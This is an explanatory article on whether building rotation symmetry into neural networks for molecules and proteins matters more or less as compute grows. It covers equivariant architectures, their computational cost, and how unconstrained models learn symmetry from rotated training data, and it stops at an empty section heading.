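# Whether built-in symmetry matters more or less as compute grows in scientific AI

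## Symmetry in neural networks, and what it means for it to matter

A symmetry of a physical system is a change that leaves the system's relevant properties unchanged. For example, rotating a molecule in empty space doesn't change its energy, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Scientists increasingly model such systems with neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's error on examples. A network can learn a symmetry from those examples, or its designers can supply it beforehand through the network's design, input features or training procedure. Knowledge of a symmetry supplied beforehand is called a symmetry prior.

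Protein structure prediction started a dispute over whether to build in symmetry. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, described by Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, had rotation symmetry built into the module that places a protein's atoms in space. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) found built-in symmetry unnecessary and left it out to simplify the design. Researchers disagree on whether the rest of scientific AI will follow. In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, Chaitanya Joshi expects models that generate structures to move away from built-in symmetry and models that simulate molecules to keep it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) conclude in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* that symmetry matters even more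 at larger scale. In their tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) call the evidence conflicting and see little use in a blanket rule either way.

### Groups, invariance and equivariance

A collection of symmetry transformations is a group if it meets four conditions. Performing any two members one after the other gives another member, the way a longer sequence is grouped does not affect the result, one member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The rotations of three-dimensional space form a group, usually written SO(3).

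Write gx for the result of applying a transformation g to an input x. A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every g and every x, so that the output stays the same when the input changes. It is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x),

so that transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. The g on the left may rotate a whole molecule while the g on the right rotates a single force vector. Invariance is the special case in which g leaves the output alone. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, gloss the two as "do not care" and "keep track". A table of all the distances between a protein's atoms is invariant, because the table does not change when the protein rotates. The atoms' coordinates do change, and so they retain the orientation that an equivariant network has to keep track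 of.

For example, suppose a molecule has two atoms, A at the origin and B at (2, 0, 0), and its bond is stretched so that the true force on B is (−3, 0, 0), which points towards A. A rotation of 90 degrees about the z axis sends any point (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). It moves B to (0, 2, 0) and turns the force on B into (0, −3, 0), which has the same length and still points at A. The energy does not change.

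An equivariant model is a network whose design guarantees rotation equivariance for any parameter values. It may get the size of the force wrong, but it makes the same mistake in every orientation. If it predicts (−2.9, 0, 0) before the rotation, it must predict (0, −2.9, 0) afterwards. Standard network components don't guarantee this. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged but maps (−1, −1), the same vector rotated by 180 degrees, to (0, 0). So an unconstrained model, one whose design lacks this guarantee, might predict (−2.9, 0, 0) for the first orientation and (0.1, −2.7, 0) for the second. Rotated back, the second prediction is (−2.7, −0.1, 0), which differs from the first.

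The size of that disagreement is the equivariance error, which is how much a model's prediction, turned back to the original orientation, varies with the orientation of the input. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) measures it by rotating a molecule at random, predicting, rotating the prediction back, and repeating. The average of these predictions over all rotations is perfectly equivariant, and the equivariance error is the mean squared distance of the individual predictions from that average. When the training loss (the error that training reduces) is a squared error, it splits exactly into the error of the averaged prediction plus the equivariance error. With just the two orientations above, the average is (−2.8, −0.05, 0). The mean squared error, summed over coordinates, is 0.055, of which 0.0425 is the error of the average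 and 0.0125 is equivariance error. A perfect symmetry prior would therefore remove a little under a quarter of this model's loss.

### The symmetries of atoms in space

Four symmetries matter here for atoms in space: permutation, translation, rotation and reflection. The numbering of the atoms is arbitrary, so reordering the list leaves the energy unchanged and reorders the forces in the same way. Shifting the whole system changes neither energy nor forces. Rotation behaves as in the example, and reflection is similar, since a mirror-image molecule has the same energy and mirrored forces. But living things build proteins in one handedness only, so a structure predictor has to tell a protein from its mirror image. An outside influence can also break a symmetry. Gravity singles out a direction, so in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) could treat their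 simulated colliding objects as fully rotation-symmetric only by including the direction of gravity as an input and rotating it along with the scene.

The dispute is mostly about rotation, because unconstrained models usually have permutation and translation symmetry built in anyway. Permutation symmetry is very easy to include, because a transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, treats its inputs as an unordered set unless its designers add labels for position. Brehmer and colleagues remark that even their plain baseline therefore has built-in assumptions, and they tested no model without permutation symmetry. Translation symmetry is nearly as easy. One subtracts the molecule's centre from every position, or gives the network only the positions of atoms relative to each other. Unlike most of these models, AlphaFold 3 has neither rotation nor translation symmetry built into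 its structure-generating module, and its training applies random rotations and shifts.

The size of the groups probably matters too. Twenty identical atoms can be listed in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, far too many to learn one by one, whereas three angles describe any orientation in space.

### Ways to supply the symmetry

The strictest way to give a network a symmetry is to build it into the architecture. Designers can make every layer equivariant, or they can rotate each input to a standard pose, run an ordinary network on it, and rotate the output back. The symmetry then holds exactly, even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) tested current models for atoms and materials. It found that the MACE, NequIP and Allegro families, which have rotation symmetry built in, mostly respected it to the limit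 of numerical precision, while PET, Orb and AllScAIP, which learn it, showed measurable errors.

Input features can also build in symmetry, fully or partly. A network that receives only distances and angles has an exactly invariant output, even if its layers are ordinary, but no directional information passes between atoms inside the network. Adding invariant features to the raw coordinates doesn't guarantee an invariant output, and training can use or ignore those features.

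An extra loss term is also soft. It penalizes wrong answers on randomly rotated copies of each example to push the network towards the symmetry, but doesn't guarantee it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used five rotated copies per example, which multiplied the training compute by six.

Data augmentation drops the extra term and trains on randomly rotated copies of the data, with the targets rotated to match. For a molecule, the energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. This works with any network, but the symmetry it teaches is approximate. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the remaining discrepancy shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many copies. In practice, most training runs go through the data repeatedly and can draw a fresh rotation on each pass, which reduces the extra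 computation.

Finally, one can leave training unchanged and average at prediction time, by running the model on several rotated copies of the input, rotating the outputs back and taking the mean. Shen and colleagues found that five to ten rotations usually give a stable average for molecules, which takes five to ten times the compute of a single prediction. For mirror symmetry, the average is exact with only two runs, one on the structure and one on its reflection.

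### Models and measures of compute

Much of the evidence comes from interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. The force on an atom is the negative slope of the energy with respect to that atom's position, f = −∂E/∂x. Chemists use these models to simulate how molecules move by repeatedly computing the forces and moving every atom a tiny step. Most training labels come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation far slower than the models trained to approximate it.

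AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. In training, the network receives atom positions with noise added and predicts the true ones. To produce a structure, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly to get the final atom positions.

Researchers measure compute in FLOPs, a count of arithmetic operations, or in GPU-hours, the time taken on real chips. Brehmer and colleagues found that models with equal FLOP counts differed by as much as a factor of ten in training time. Their equivariant model, which performs many small operations, was among those that used the chips poorly. The better model for a given number of FLOPs can therefore be the worse one for a given number of GPU-hours. Neither figure covers the compute needed to run the model after training, where the ranking of models may change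 again. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that unconstrained models run very efficiently once trained but often need more passes through the data during training.

Error tends to fall with training compute along a simple curve, the scaling law

L = F / C^g,

where L is the error and C the compute. The prefactor F sets the level of the curve and the exponent g sets how fast it falls. With g = 0.25, halving the error takes sixteen times the compute. Some versions add a constant for error that no amount of compute removes, though in both of the scaling studies named above the researchers set it to zero.

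### Three meanings of "matters more"

People who ask whether symmetry matters more as compute grows may have different quantities in mind, and some of the disagreement comes from this.

The commonest is the ratio of errors at equal compute. Let the subscript u mark an unconstrained model and e an equivariant one. Dividing one scaling law by the other gives

L_u / L_e = (F_u / F_e) · C^(g_e − g_u),

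so everything turns on the exponents. Suppose the unconstrained model starts with twice the error, and compute then grows a thousandfold. If the equivariant model's exponent is larger by 0.1, the ratio rises from two to about four. If the exponents are equal and only the prefactors differ, it stays at two. If the unconstrained model's exponent is larger by 0.1, the gap has closed, and beyond that point the unconstrained model is ahead.

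Even a constant error ratio can mean a large difference in compute. With both exponents at 0.25, an unconstrained model with twice the error of a constrained one needs, at any budget, sixteen times the compute to match it. When the budget is already large, that is very expensive.

The best-known reason to expect the gap to close comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and he named symmetries among the things to leave out.

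Sutton's lesson may not carry over to molecules. It concerns simplified human ideas about a complicated world, which hold a system back once it could do better without them. The rotation symmetry of an isolated molecule is exact, so building it in doesn't give the model a false assumption, though it can make the model slower or harder to train. Brehmer and colleagues suggest the benefit might last because training narrows down a set of candidate functions, and an equivariant model starts from a smaller set that still contains the right one. They measured a roughly constant ratio on colliding rigid objects, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured a growing one on interatomic potentials.

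Symmetry can also matter by changing how many examples a model needs to reach a given error. This is a separate question from compute, because a laboratory can have plenty of compute and few measurements. In image classification, *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares a standard network with a version that has 90-degree rotations built in, both trained from scratch on nine datasets. The built-in version's lead in accuracy shrank by 9.72 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. This result doesn't show what would happen if the data stayed fixed and the compute grew.

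In the last sense, symmetry matters because some uses need it to hold exactly or very nearly, however accurate the model is otherwise. Joshi contrasts simulation with generation on this basis. A simulation needs a smooth and physically sensible energy, and he thinks built-in symmetry helps produce one, though he concedes that replies from other researchers made him less sure. A diffusion model, however, can turn two rotated copies of the same noise into two different structures without harm, as long as both are plausible. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) favours a middle course for physical models, keeping the network unconstrained and adding only the few built-in constraints that the task requires.

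More compute usually shrinks the equivariance error but does not guarantee equivariance. In the 2026 check of interatomic potentials, some models without built-in mirror symmetry had learned it to machine precision, while others of the same construction failed the test. Training set size alone did not predict which models failed.

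## How rotation symmetry is built into a network, and what it costs

Interatomic potentials usually treat a structure as a graph. Each atom is a node with a list of numbers called its features, and a link joins every pair of atoms closer than a cutoff distance, often 5 or 6 ångströms. In each layer, an atom adds up the messages from its neighbours and uses the sum to update its own features. The designs below differ in what a message may contain and what the network may do with it.

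### Distances, angles and vectors

The simplest design gives the network only quantities that rotation does not change. SchNet, an early model of this kind, computes each message from the neighbour's features and its distance, so the predicted energy is invariant. The forces come from the gradient of that energy, which rotates with the molecule, so they are exactly equivariant.

Distances alone lose information, however. An atom with two neighbours one ångström away receives the same two messages whether the neighbours sit at right angles or on opposite sides. Later models such as DimeNet and GemNet add the angles, which takes much more computation when there are many neighbours. An atom with 20 neighbours has 20 distances but 190 angles between pairs of neighbours. Still, Shen and colleagues regard built-in invariance as relatively uncontroversial for invariant targets, because distances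 and angles are informative and quick to compute.

The next step is to let features point somewhere. *E(n) Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2021) introduced EGNN, which keeps ordinary scalar features for each atom and also moves the atom's position x in every layer. Up to a constant factor, the rule is

x_i′ = x_i + Σ_j (x_i − x_j) · s_ij,

where the network computes the single number s_ij from the distance between atoms i and j and from their scalar features. Rotating the molecule rotates every difference x_i − x_j and leaves every s_ij unchanged, so the new positions rotate as well. The rule is cheap, but vectors have a blind spot. If an atom sits midway between two identical neighbours, the two arrows cancel, and the sum is the same as if the atom had no neighbours at all.

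### One tensor-product layer, step by step

Finer patterns do not cancel in this way. *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) describes NequIP, a model that gives each atom features of several tensor orders. A feature of order l is a block of 2l + 1 numbers, so a scalar has one, a vector has three and an order-2 feature has five. The block describes a pattern on a sphere as a sum of standard patterns called spherical harmonics. An order-1 pattern has opposite signs at opposite points, but an order-2 pattern has the same value at both, so two neighbours on opposite sides of an atom reinforce each other. When the molecule rotates, each block is multiplied by a known matrix, the Wigner matrix of its order, and its numbers never mix with those of another block. EGNN belongs to the same family because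 its difference vectors are proportional to spherical harmonics of order 1, as *Are High-Degree Representations Really Unnecessary in Equivariant Graph Neural Networks?* (2024) points out.

For each neighbour, a NequIP layer takes in the neighbour's features v, its distance r and its direction, which the layer turns into spherical harmonics Y. It computes

message = R(r) · C[Y, v]

and adds up the messages from all neighbours. R is a small ordinary network that sees only the distance. C is the Clebsch-Gordan tensor product. It multiplies every number in Y by every number in v, then recombines the products, using fixed coefficients familiar from quantum mechanics, into new blocks of definite order. Combining orders l₁ and l₂ gives every order from |l₁ − l₂| to l₁ + l₂.

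The nine pairwise products of two vectors' components combine into the dot product (one number), the cross product (three) and a block of order 2 (five). If the direction is (1, 0, 0) and the neighbour's feature is (2, 0, 1), the dot product is 2 and the cross product is (0, −1, 0). Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees about the z axis changes the direction to (0, 1, 0) and the feature to (0, 2, 1). The dot product is still 2, and the cross product becomes (1, 0, 0), which is the old cross product rotated by the same 90 degrees. The Clebsch-Gordan coefficients guarantee that outputs rotate consistently with their inputs for every pair of orders.

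The output rotates correctly whatever parameter values training produces. The product's learned parameters are all in R, which depends only on distance and so has the same value in every orientation. Scaling a block by that value preserves its rotation rule, as does adding blocks that follow the same rule. The rest of the layer is restricted to match. Linear steps may mix blocks of the same order l, but must apply the same weight to all 2l + 1 numbers in a block. At the end, the network computes an energy for each atom from the order-0 features and differentiates the total to get the forces. Keeping only order-0 features throughout gives a distance-only model much like SchNet.

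MACE (Batatia, Kovács and colleagues, 2022) represents interactions among more atoms in each layer. A NequIP message depends on two atoms at a time, so a model needs several layers to represent how groups of atoms act together. MACE first sums the neighbours' contributions and then multiplies the sum by itself, again with Clebsch-Gordan coefficients. The product of two sums contains every pair of neighbours, so the network gets the many-atom terms without listing them. With messages that involve four atoms, two layers were enough where comparable models needed up to five. Fewer layers also make a simulation easier to spread over several GPUs, because each atom's energy depends on a smaller neighbourhood.

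### Cost against tensor order

This layer requires a lot of computation because of the tensor product. If L is the highest order a model keeps, there are roughly L³ combinations of feature order, direction order and output order, and each requires work on a table with roughly L³ entries. The total work grows as L⁶, so doubling L multiplies it by 64. This is why most early models of this type stopped at order 1 or 2.

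Passaro and Zitnick (2023), in *Reducing SO(3) Convolutions to SO(2) for Efficient Equivariant GNNs*, showed how to avoid using most of the Clebsch-Gordan table. For each pair of atoms, their layer first rotates the features so that the line between the atoms lies along a fixed axis. The pattern that encodes this direction then looks the same all the way round the axis, so only one of its 2l + 1 spherical harmonics is nonzero for each l. The remaining table entries connect an output number that varies m times around the axis only to input numbers that also vary m times, so the tensor product becomes one ordinary matrix multiplication for each m. The layer then rotates the result back. The roughly L matrices have about L² entries each, and the rotations also take about L³ operations, so doubling L now multiplies the work by eight.

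The symmetry is preserved because, once the line between the atoms is fixed, the molecule can only rotate around that line, and applying such a rotation before or after the matrix multiplications gives the same result. Passaro and Zitnick proved that the weights of the new form correspond one to one with those of the old, so the new form can represent everything the old one could. *EquiformerV2* (2023) used the same operation in a transformer, and later potentials such as eSEN and UMA rely on it.

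With the cheaper product, Passaro and Zitnick could test whether high orders help. They trained versions of their network, eSCN, on two million structures of molecules on catalyst surfaces:

| Highest order L | Force error (meV/Å) | Energy error (meV) | Structures per GPU-second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.7 | 307 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 22.2 | 291 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 21.3 | 294 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 21.3 | 296 | 4.4 |

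The error in forces, which depend on direction, fell up to order 6, while the energy error barely changed after order 4. Speed fell by a factor of 2.2 between orders 2 and 8, far less than the factor of 64 that L³ scaling predicts, at least partly because the network kept only values of m up to 2. GemNet-OC, which works from distances and angles, processed 18.3 structures per GPU-second with a force error of 25.7. The order-6 network took 2.7 times as long per structure, but its force error was 17% lower.

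eSCN gains some of that speed by being less exact. Between its matrix multiplications, it evaluates each pattern at sample points on a sphere, applies an ordinary function there and converts back. Because the number of points is finite, the result is only nearly equivariant. Passaro and Zitnick note that achieving equivariance to numerical precision can take a lot of computation.

### Geometric algebra

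A different design avoids high orders. GATr, introduced in *Geometric Algebra Transformer* (2023), stores its features as multivectors, sets of sixteen numbers that can represent points, lines and planes in one format. Under rotation the sixteen numbers split into four scalars and four vectors, so the features never go above order 1. *Euclidean, Projective, Conformal* (2023) summarises the changes to an ordinary transformer. Linear layers use only maps that respect rotations, reflections and translations, and the network combines pairs of multivectors with two products that also respect these symmetries. The attention step, in which each object takes a weighted average over the others, computes its weights from invariant quantities, so the average rotates along with the features being averaged.

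GATr has some overhead, but its compute grows with the number of objects in the same way as a plain transformer's. In its introductory paper, it scaled far better than the earlier equivariant networks it was tested against. Brehmer and colleagues later used this design for their scaling experiments.

### Why FLOPs understate running time

GPUs reach their rated speed on large, dense matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in a transformer. A Clebsch-Gordan product involves many small tables that are mostly zeros, and the chip can spend more time moving numbers in and out of memory than multiplying them. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which equivariant networks ran 10 to 100 times slower than unconstrained ones, but they add that less optimised code explains part of the difference. They call the whole handicap the "efficiency gap". It also includes slower progress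 per training step, since several groups found that loosening exact symmetry made networks easier to train.

Frame alignment restores dense matrices but adds memory traffic. *TrimSO(2)* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the data through one such layer. The program copies each atom's features once for every neighbour, rotates the copies, multiplies, recombines the results and rotates them back. Standard code writes the output of each step to the GPU's main memory and reads it back for the next. Wang and colleagues count eight avoidable arrays per layer if the model keeps every m. For a model with order 6, 128 channels and 20 neighbours per atom, these add about 8 megabytes of traffic per atom in every layer. Training on forces increases the memory burden. Forces are already a derivative of the energy, so fitting them means differentiating twice, and the program has to keep many arrays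 in memory for longer.

TrimSO(2) merges neighbouring steps so that their intermediate results stay on the chip, but leaves the dense matrix multiplications unchanged. It made training of eSEN, UMA and EquiformerV3 2.07 to 2.94 times faster, with 3.81 to 9.88 times less memory traffic and 1.53 to 3.16 times lower peak memory. More than half of the original training time was therefore overhead that a count of the network's arithmetic does not include.

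### What a low tensor order loses

Designers can also save computing time by keeping L low. MACE then reaches higher orders by multiplying features. With L = 2 and products of three features, it can build outputs up to order 6. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, tested whether this works when the target has a high order. Their target was part of the Hamiltonian, the matrix from which a quantum calculation obtains the electrons' energies. The part that belongs to a single atom splits into blocks of order 0 to 6.

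The test structures were gold crystals of 64 atoms, each atom slightly displaced from its regular site. In the undisturbed crystal, the surroundings of each atom have the symmetry of an octahedron, so all sums over neighbours of order 1, 2, 3 and 5 cancel exactly. Order 4 is the lowest order above 0 that survives. In a model that stops at order 3, all the sums above order 0 are therefore zero, and so are their products. Small displacements make these sums small but not zero, and the network then needs multipliers that change very steeply from one structure to the next, which are hard to learn.

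Abbott and colleagues fitted each model to one structure and tested it on 99 others. MACE could not fit blocks beyond the reach of its products. It did fit blocks that it could reach only through products, but its predictions for them on new structures were often no better than predicting zero. Its fit carried over to new structures only for blocks of order L or lower. Model size was not the cause, since a version with L = 6 and only 0.34 million parameters had errors of 2.5 to 9.1% on new structures for orders 1 to 6.

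They ran the same test on PET, an unconstrained transformer from the same research group. PET has no tensor order to cut off. It fitted every block and predicted them all on new structures, although the smallest version needed a separate output stage for each block to learn the highest order. But training PET took 10 to 11 hours on one GPU, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 hours for MACE. PET trained for 50,000 steps, each with 128 randomly rotated copies of the structure.

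This is a hard case for truncation because it combines nearly perfect symmetry, a single training structure and targets up to order 6. An interatomic potential outputs only energies and forces, which are of order 0 and 1, and on the catalyst data force predictions improved little above order 4. In most molecules, messages from less symmetric neighbours supply the missing directions, though Abbott and colleagues note that the problem can persist in periodic structures such as chains and honeycomb lattices. The loss is therefore serious mainly for models of electronic structure, whose targets are high-order.

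### How far the speed gap has narrowed in 2026

TrimSO(2) is one of several recent attempts to make equivariant models faster while keeping the symmetry. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) sped up the training of NequIP and its relative Allegro by a factor of 5 to 10 by compiling the whole network into optimised code, using faster routines for the tensor products and doing part of the arithmetic at lower precision. Training on more than 100 million structures then took about 100 to 750 GPU-hours. They also dropped the labels that track how each feature behaves under reflection, which made the models 1.5 to 2 times faster and changed accuracy by less than 3%.

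Kavanagh and colleagues' largest NequIP model has order 4 and 32 million parameters. In simulations it ran about ten times faster than an eSEN model with the same combined benchmark score, even though its computation grows faster with the order L. NequIP uses the full Clebsch-Gordan product, which scales as L⁶, while eSEN uses the aligned version, which scales as L³. They attribute the speed to fast tensor-product routines and a careful choice of model settings. At orders this low, how well the code suits the chip can matter more than the exponent.

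Other work speeds up models that are already trained. *Train for Accuracy, Execute at Scale* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents Symmetrix-XL, which runs existing MACE models with their weights unchanged. It computes each atom pair's contribution when it is needed for the sum, then discards it and recomputes it later if necessary. It also generates code for the particular network and can process atoms in batches that reuse the same memory. Simulation steps were 3.1 to 5.0 times faster than with an already optimised version of MACE. The largest system that fitted on one 80-gigabyte GPU grew from 24,565 atoms to 11.24 million, although the test at the larger size covered only two force evaluations. On 64 GPUs, Symmetrix-XL simulated 703 million atoms.

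Rewriting the program could have changed its predictions, so Fu and colleagues compared the new version with the original. They let 256,963 crystal structures settle into their lowest-energy shapes, and 98.2% ended within 0.0001 ångströms of the published results.

All these gains are measured against other equivariant models. The gold experiment compares an equivariant model, MACE, directly with an unconstrained one, PET. With the standard software library, the smallest MACE model that kept all six orders took 41 microseconds per atom, against 4.3 for a PET model of similar size. That is almost a factor of ten, the lower end of the range Shen and colleagues cite. NVIDIA's optimised routines cut MACE's time to 7.4 microseconds, 1.7 times PET's. These timings are for a single prediction without derivatives, so they do not show how the two would compare in training or in a simulation that needs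 forces.

The memory gap is wider. On a single GPU, the largest PET model of Abbott and colleagues for electron densities could handle 14 times as many atoms as the NequIP model they compared it with. But the NequIP model ran without anything like Symmetrix-XL, which raised MACE's capacity about 460-fold through software alone, so at least part of the gap probably comes from the code.

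## How a network without built-in symmetry learns it

PET, the unconstrained transformer in the gold experiment, learned rotation symmetry by training on 128 randomly rotated copies of the structure at every step. This technique, data augmentation, is the usual way to train an unconstrained model on atoms.

### Data augmentation, step by step

For each training structure, the program draws a random rotation, with every orientation equally likely, and applies it to the atom positions and the forces. The network makes its predictions for the rotated structure, and training adjusts the parameters to bring those predictions closer to the rotated labels.

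When a structure is rotated, the correct forces rotate with it. A network whose predictions don't rotate in the same way must be wrong in at least one orientation, so the function with the lowest possible loss is equivariant. But training only approaches that function, and it pushes the network towards symmetry only on structures like those in the training set.

Rotated copies also keep a network from memorizing its examples. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained an unconstrained model on 1% of their molecules for 100 passes. Without rotations, the error followed a scaling law at first, then departed from it as the network overfitted. With a random rotation on each pass, the error followed the same law as it did in a single pass through the full set.

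### How much of the loss is equivariance error

To see how well this training teaches symmetry, Shen and colleagues measured what share of the loss is equivariance error. The rest is the error of the averaged prediction, which includes mistakes an equivariant model can also make, such as a force that is 10% too large in every orientation.

They tracked the equivariance share on held-out data while training three unconstrained networks:

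- EScAIP, an interatomic potential with 6 million parameters, trained on 950,000 examples of small molecules.
- Proteína, which generates protein backbones by flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts the velocity that carries noisy atom positions towards a realistic structure. Its training set had 225,000 proteins.
- VoxMol, a network with 111 million parameters that removes noise from molecules drawn as densities on a grid of small cubes. Because of the grid, its training used only 16 rotations, all built from quarter turns.

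In all three models, the equivariance error fell to about 2% of the loss or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. VoxMol started at about 80%, and EScAIP got down to 0.1%. EScAIP models with 1, 4 and 6 million parameters behaved almost alike, while changing the optimizer or learning rate made more difference. The number of steps hardly depended on the amount of data. Proteína needed about 4% of one pass through the full training set and around 53 passes through a set of 200 proteins, which is a similar number of steps.

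The equivariance error's share of the total error did not always stay so low. In EScAIP it went back up from 0.1% to 0.3%, because the equivariance error levelled off while the error of the averaged prediction kept falling. In VoxMol it was 5 to 10% after 50,000 steps. When EScAIP had only 500 or 5,000 training examples, the equivariance error itself rose late in training, which looks like overfitting. In Proteína the share depended on how much noise was left in the structure. After a million steps it was 0.04% for pure noise, about 6% nine tenths of the way to a finished structure, and 3% just before the end.

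Shen and colleagues explain the fast early drop by the shape of the loss. They compared condition numbers, the ratio of a loss's largest to smallest curvature across parameter directions. A large condition number slows training, because steps small enough for the sharply curved directions make slow progress along the flat ones. After 500 steps, EScAIP's condition number was about 10⁹ for the error of the averaged prediction and 10⁶ for the equivariance error. The condition number for the averaged prediction's error was also larger in Proteína, by a factor of about 100, and in VoxMol, by a factor of about 10. They measured only a small subset of each network's parameters, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

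EScAIP is also an easy case. Its internal features are rotation-invariant by design, and only the last step can break the symmetry. That step multiplies the x, y and z components of the vectors between atoms by numbers computed with three separate sets of weights. The output is equivariant exactly when the three sets are equal, so that is all EScAIP has to learn. Proteína and VoxMol have no such shortcut, but their equivariance error dropped just as quickly.

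Domina and colleagues found a larger share in PET, which they trained for 2,000 passes over a varied set of molecules and materials. The median ratio of equivariance error to total error was 10% for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stress (the force per unit area on the walls of a simulated cell). Squaring these ratios, to compare them with the shares of squared loss that Shen and colleagues report, gives roughly 1%, 10% and 7%. The network output these forces and stresses directly. Forces computed as the slope of the energy get their direction from the differentiation, so their symmetry depends only on how invariant the energy is.

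### Which symmetries a network can learn from copies

Rotation is one of the easier symmetries to learn from transformed copies of a structure. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* roughly estimates how many copies are needed to cover each symmetry. The estimate assumes that a potential changes substantially when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångströms, so the copies have to be about that close together.

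| Symmetry | Copies needed | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion (flipping every position through a point) | 2 | The structure and its mirror image |
| Rotation | about 20,000 | Points 0.1 Å apart on a sphere of radius 4 Å |
| Translation in a periodic cell 10 Å wide | about 1,000,000 | 100 shifts in each of three directions |
| Permutation of 30 neighbours | 30!, about 2.7 × 10³² | Every possible order |

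A structure that does not repeat in space can be translated in infinitely many ways, and a network trained on a limited range of positions would fail outside that range. The estimate fits common practice, since nearly all current potentials have permutation and translation symmetry built in, and several recent ones leave rotation to be learned. Many potentials also have energy conservation built in, which there is no simple way to teach with transformed copies of the training data.

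The figure for rotation is probably too low. It includes only the positions that one distant atom can reach, but the structure can also turn about the line from the center of rotation to that atom. Including these turns at the same resolution multiplies the figure by about 250, to about 5 million orientations.

In practice networks need far fewer copies, because they do not learn the symmetry separately for each structure. EScAIP reached its low equivariance error about a quarter of the way through its first pass over the training data, so it had learned the symmetry from different molecules in different orientations. For permutations, even a large reduction in the number of copies would probably still leave too many.

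Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a very small two-layer transformer to classify objects given as sets of points. They used a limited number of transformed copies per object and measured how much the predicted class probabilities changed under new transformations. The network learned shifts, rotations and changes of scale from few copies. Combinations of these were harder, and transformations that change angles, such as shearing and uneven stretching, were hardest. Accuracy on the angle-changing transformations stayed lower even with many copies.

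They also trained on small transformations and tested on larger ones. The transformer kept much of its invariance beyond its training range, although translation was the hardest symmetry to extend for all three kinds of network they compared. This is a better result for translation than the estimate above suggests. But a network can sort furniture into ten categories despite errors that would ruin a potential that has to resolve tenths of an ångström.

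### How attention comes to respect rotations

A transformer updates each point with a weighted average over all the points. The weights come from attention scores, one for each pair of points. If the features of points i and j are simply their coordinates, the score is, up to a constant,

score = x_i · (B x_j),

where the matrix B is the product of two learned matrices. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the ordinary dot product, which depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. For example, the points (2, 0) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 2. A rotation of 90 degrees moves them to (0, 2) and (−1, 1), and the dot product is still 2. If B instead kept only the first coordinate of each point, the score would drop from 2 to 0. Random rotations during training make the second kind of B costly, because the same object then gets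 different weights in different orientations.

The attention weights for a point depend only on the differences between its scores, so B does not have to be exactly a multiple of the identity, as long as rotation preserves those differences on the data. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained their transformer on 16 rotated copies of each object and found that the attention weights for new objects hardly changed when the objects rotated.

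The network learned to handle translation differently. Every point's attention settled on one landmark point, and the layer then subtracted that landmark's features from those of the other points. This works because positions relative to a landmark do not change when the whole object moves. Designers of interatomic potentials build in a similar method when they give the network only relative positions.

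Invariant attention weights also help when the output has to rotate with the input, because a weighted average of vectors then rotates with the vectors, as in GATr. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the direction in which a surface faces, its attention weights were again nearly invariant. The matrix that produces the vectors to be averaged did not have the form needed to make its outputs rotate correctly for every input. Its outputs still rotated almost correctly on the test objects, so the symmetry seems to hold near the data but not everywhere.

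These experiments used small models and everyday shapes, and other networks may work differently. Shen and colleagues found that VoxMol's internal features were neither invariant nor equivariant. Rotating a molecule changed these features about as much as replacing it with another molecule, yet the output was nearly equivariant.

A network can learn some symmetries much later in training than others. Domina and colleagues found that PET's outputs behaved like scalars for about the first 20 passes of training, whatever the target. The forces then abruptly began to behave like vectors, but the order-2 part of the stress appeared only after about 200 passes. In a separate test, the target was a pseudoscalar, a number that keeps its size but changes sign under mirror reflection. PET made no progress for about 120 passes and then improved rapidly. A network has to combine at least three vectors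 to form a pseudoscalar, and PET's input contains only distances and single vectors.

### Equivariance error and model size

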